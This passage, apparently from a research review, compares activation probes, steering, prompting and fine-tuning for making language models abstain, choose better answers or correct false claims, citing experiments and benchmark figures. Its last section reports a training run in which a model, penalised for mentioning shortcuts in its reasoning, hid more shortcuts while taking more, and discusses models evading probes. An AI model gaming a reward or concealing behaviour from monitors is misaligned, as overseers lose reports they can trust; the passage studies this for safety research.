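The probe had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, down from 0.716 on held-out answers to the training questions. Liu attributes most of the drop to the more random sampling used to generate the training answers. Five measures of uncertainty based on the model's output did worse than the probe, and the best of them had an AUROC of 0.569. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

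### Choosing between several answers

Liu also had the model answer each question ten times and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7%, and every question still got an answer, but it took ten times as much computation. This majority voting doesn't use a readout. It fixes errors on questions that the model usually gets right, but it corrected only 18.6% of the others.

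A probe can instead choose among several sampled answers by picking the one it scores highest. With three samples per question, the probe reached 70.6% and voting 69.2%, a difference that could be chance. With ten samples, the probe reached 70.7% and voting 72.7%. More samples probably didn't help the probe because each one is also another chance for a wrong answer to score highest.

For 94.2% of the questions, at least one of the ten answers was right. Some of those would be lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice, but a better probe could still gain much more. With selection, unlike steering, a more accurate readout leads directly to better answers.

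### Steering towards "I don't know"

Steering can also aim to make a model decline to answer, rather than correct its answer. That should be easier, because the same change suits every question the model can't answer. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, using the same three models they used to compare probing and steering directions.

Sadeghi and Becker had each model give its most likely answer and five randomly sampled ones, and allowed it to reply "I don't know". If none of the six answers was right, they called a wrong answer confident when at least four of the five samples repeated it, and uncertain when at most two did. The steering vector was the mean difference between questions where none of the six answers was right and questions where at least one was. The models had already abstained on 68% to 92% of the first group, depending on the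 model, so the vector mostly represents abstaining and only indirectly represents not knowing.

They also tried a gated version, which steered the model only on questions that a probe flagged as ones it probably could not answer correctly. They set the probe's threshold so that it flagged about one in ten correctly answered questions. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the abstention rate for each kind of answer.

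| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Uncertain errors, gated | Correct answers, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 4 | 3 | 25 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 0.8 | 17 | 0.6 |

Random pushes with the same side effect added only 1 to 9 points on uncertain errors, so the vector has a specific effect. But it did little to the confident errors, which outnumber the uncertain ones in Llama and Gemma. In Gemma, steering turned about 70 of 904 wrong answers into abstentions and lost 5 of 644 correct ones. The gain outweighs the loss, but most of the errors remain.

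Steering rarely produced the right answer. Each model had between 33 and 71 questions where its main answer was wrong but one of its samples was right. Steering corrected 3% to 11% of these, and a random push corrected 6% to 9%. Sadeghi and Becker interpret the corrected cases as near-ties that any small push could change.

The gate protected correct answers in Llama and Qwen. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker had required it to keep at least 80% of the ungated push's gain on uncertain errors while losing at most half as many correct answers, and only Qwen met both conditions. A weaker push on every question is a fairer comparison, because it also loses fewer correct answers. When it lost as many correct answers as the gate did, the weaker push gained 25 points on uncertain errors in Llama, 12 in Qwen and 15 in Gemma. The gate gained more in all three models, but by a wide margin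 only in Qwen.

Whether the gate needs hidden states is less clear. Sadeghi and Becker built another gate from the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. In Llama, that gate kept 90% of the gain at 46% of the cost, meeting both conditions that the probe had not met together, but it failed in the other two models.

Other experiments confirm that abstention is easy to steer. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), a previously published steering method raised abstentions from 132 to 316 on 400 questions about subjects such as songs and movies. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction for confidence on 500 held-out questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of them under the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Pushing towards high confidence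 moved probability from the option to abstain to the answers. This makes a model answer more often, but there is no reason to expect the extra answers to be right.

### Steering only when it is likely to help

A gate can vary the strength of the push instead of switching it on or off. *Dr. No* (2026) takes models that answer questions about images and steers them towards abstaining when the image doesn't settle the question. A uniform push can make such a model abstain even when it could have answered. The gated version therefore reads a few autoencoder features associated with abstention and pushes harder when they are more active. At its strictest setting, it doesn't push at all when they are only weakly active.

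Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, apply the same idea to errors in general. Their method, MERA, uses a probe that estimates the chance *p̂* that the model is making an error. It looks for the smallest push *v* that brings this estimate down to a limit *α*:

*minimise ‖v‖² subject to p̂(h + v) ≤ α*

If the estimate is already below the limit, the smallest push is zero and the model runs as usual. MERA also calibrates when and how much to steer, and doesn't steer if it can't make a confident correction. The "abstention" in the paper's subtitle refers to the steering method abstaining, not the model.

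This protects right answers but doesn't by itself repair wrong ones. With a linear probe, the smallest push is along the probe's weights, and pushing in that direction often steers the model poorly. Like the robot controller, MERA guarantees a change only in the probe's estimate, not in the model's behaviour.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared MERA with its own method for adapting steering strength. The goal was to make models write less toxic text without losing accuracy on MMLU exam questions. MERA always did better than plain Inference-Time Intervention. It matched the paper's adaptive version of that intervention on Gemma 2 2B but did worse on the other models, especially two Qwen 2.5 models. Because the comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, it may understate what MERA could achieve with careful tuning.

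A readout can also come too late. *Steering When Necessary* notes that by the time a probe detects a problem, the model has often already written the tokens that cause it. Its method goes back to those tokens and steers the model as it rewrites them. This fits the profit-and-loss example, in which steering almost never worked once the model had written "loss".

### Prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest way to get a different reply is to prompt the model for one. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. One test was detecting the concept in a text, and the other was getting the model to include it in its replies to ordinary instructions.

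An AI judge rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. The table shows averages over both models. For detection, "prompting" means asking an AI model whether the text contains the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Changing the reply (0 to 2) |
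|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well as the probe, and prompting steered far better than either. Detection was an easy test, since a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.914.

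Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, a method that trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to make the model write texts that contain it. The resulting directions steered the model more than five times as well as the probe's weights and detected concepts about as accurately. A direction can therefore be good at both tasks, at least for concepts like these, if its training includes its effect on the model's output.

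Later work has narrowed the gap without reversing it. *Steering LLMs?* reports that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA's score on AxBench if researchers use labelled data to choose and name the features, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting. Results elsewhere are more mixed. Bas and Novak found steering about as effective as prompting for personality traits, and Donnelly and colleagues found that a steering vector worked better than telling the model it was deployed.

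Prompting did well on AxBench partly because the prompt could name what the reply should contain. A prompt can rarely do that for errors, because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong or what should replace them. Liu tried ten prompts on the medical questions, and the best raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which is within the noise. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answers corrected 133 wrong answers but made 208 correct ones wrong.

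Fine-tuning needs examples with the right answers, but not a description of the error. When researchers have such examples, it can work very well. For the engineering sketches, 400 labelled pairs brought the models up to the level of the best probes.

### Using probe scores as rewards

A readout can help with both problems, because it can show which claims to question and can replace some of the labels in training. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used it for both. They work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, and wanted Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Their system has five steps:

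1. A probe finds each passage in the answer that makes a checkable claim.
2. Another probe reads the hidden states across that passage and estimates the chance that the claim is false.
3. If the chance is high, the model sees the claim again in a separate conversation and has to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. A reward probe scores the response. Retractions and corrections each have their own probe, because a good correction also has to supply a true replacement.
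5. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that responses with high scores become more likely.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, produced the labels for all the probes by searching the web to check claims. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. Once the reward probes were trained, using them to compute the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini.

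The final system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide this into three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 13 points came from retractions and corrections that resolved a false claim.
- 35 points came from inserting these retractions and corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made fewer of its later claims false.

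Only the first part remains if someone switches the probes off. The largest part doesn't depend much on the training. The original model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same probes and inserted corrections, so finding the doubtful claims and asking about them accounts for roughly half of the total reduction.

The system also missed 44% of the false claims in the final tests. It corrected 22% of the ones it caught, retracted 36%, and handled the rest badly. Overall, it corrected about one in eight false claims and retracted about one in five.

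The model does not seem to have improved simply by saying less. Its answers averaged 63.6 checkable claims before training, 63.4 after training without inserted corrections, and 59.1 with them. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 2 points, and nine other benchmarks changed by 1 point or less. A bigger concern is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final answers. If Gemini wrongly accepts certain false claims, the training could have encouraged them and the evaluation would not have shown it. Prasad and colleagues checked many of Gemini's judgments by hand to reduce this risk.

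The team took 256 responses to each false claim and selected one, either by the scores of reward probes, which read Gemma's hidden states, or by ratings that Gemma gave in words. Selecting by probe scores succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than selecting by Gemma's ratings. Steering might not have closed this gap between Gemma's hidden states and its output, but selecting a response didn't require changing any hidden states.

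### When a model learns to satisfy the readout

Training makes a model do whatever raises its score, even if that isn't what the developers intended. In the worst case, the model keeps the bad behaviour and loses only the signs that the monitor detects. The monitor then shows an improvement even though the model has become worse.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example that Google came across by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention in that reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Because the penalty acted on text and not on hidden states, this is only indirect evidence about probes.

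Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives further details. The run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, so someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement.

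In a similar run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, because we can't tell from the quoted passage whether they also increased in the comparison run.

A small amount of such training may still do more good than harm. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that including a monitor of the written reasoning in the reward could make models more capable and better aligned when training pressure was low, but developers don't know in advance how much pressure is too much.

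*Features as Rewards* is the most direct evidence from 2026 about training on activation probes, and its result is encouraging. The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could not raise its reward just by changing its own hidden states. The reward also depended on whether the response was legible and to the point, which the original model judged in words.

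After training, the reward probes worked about equally well on the frozen copy and on the trained model. The probes for detecting false claims were never part of the reward, and 85% of the claims they flagged in the final tests were false. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, the model learned to correct false claims more easily than it could learn to evade the probes. They add that this could change with more training, and their run lasted only 360 steps.

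The team kept the monitoring probes out of the reward, so training did not directly influence their readout. They also used web searches as a check that did not depend on hidden states. A similar system for deception would have the first safeguard but usually not the second, because a web search cannot establish what a model believed when it gave an answer.
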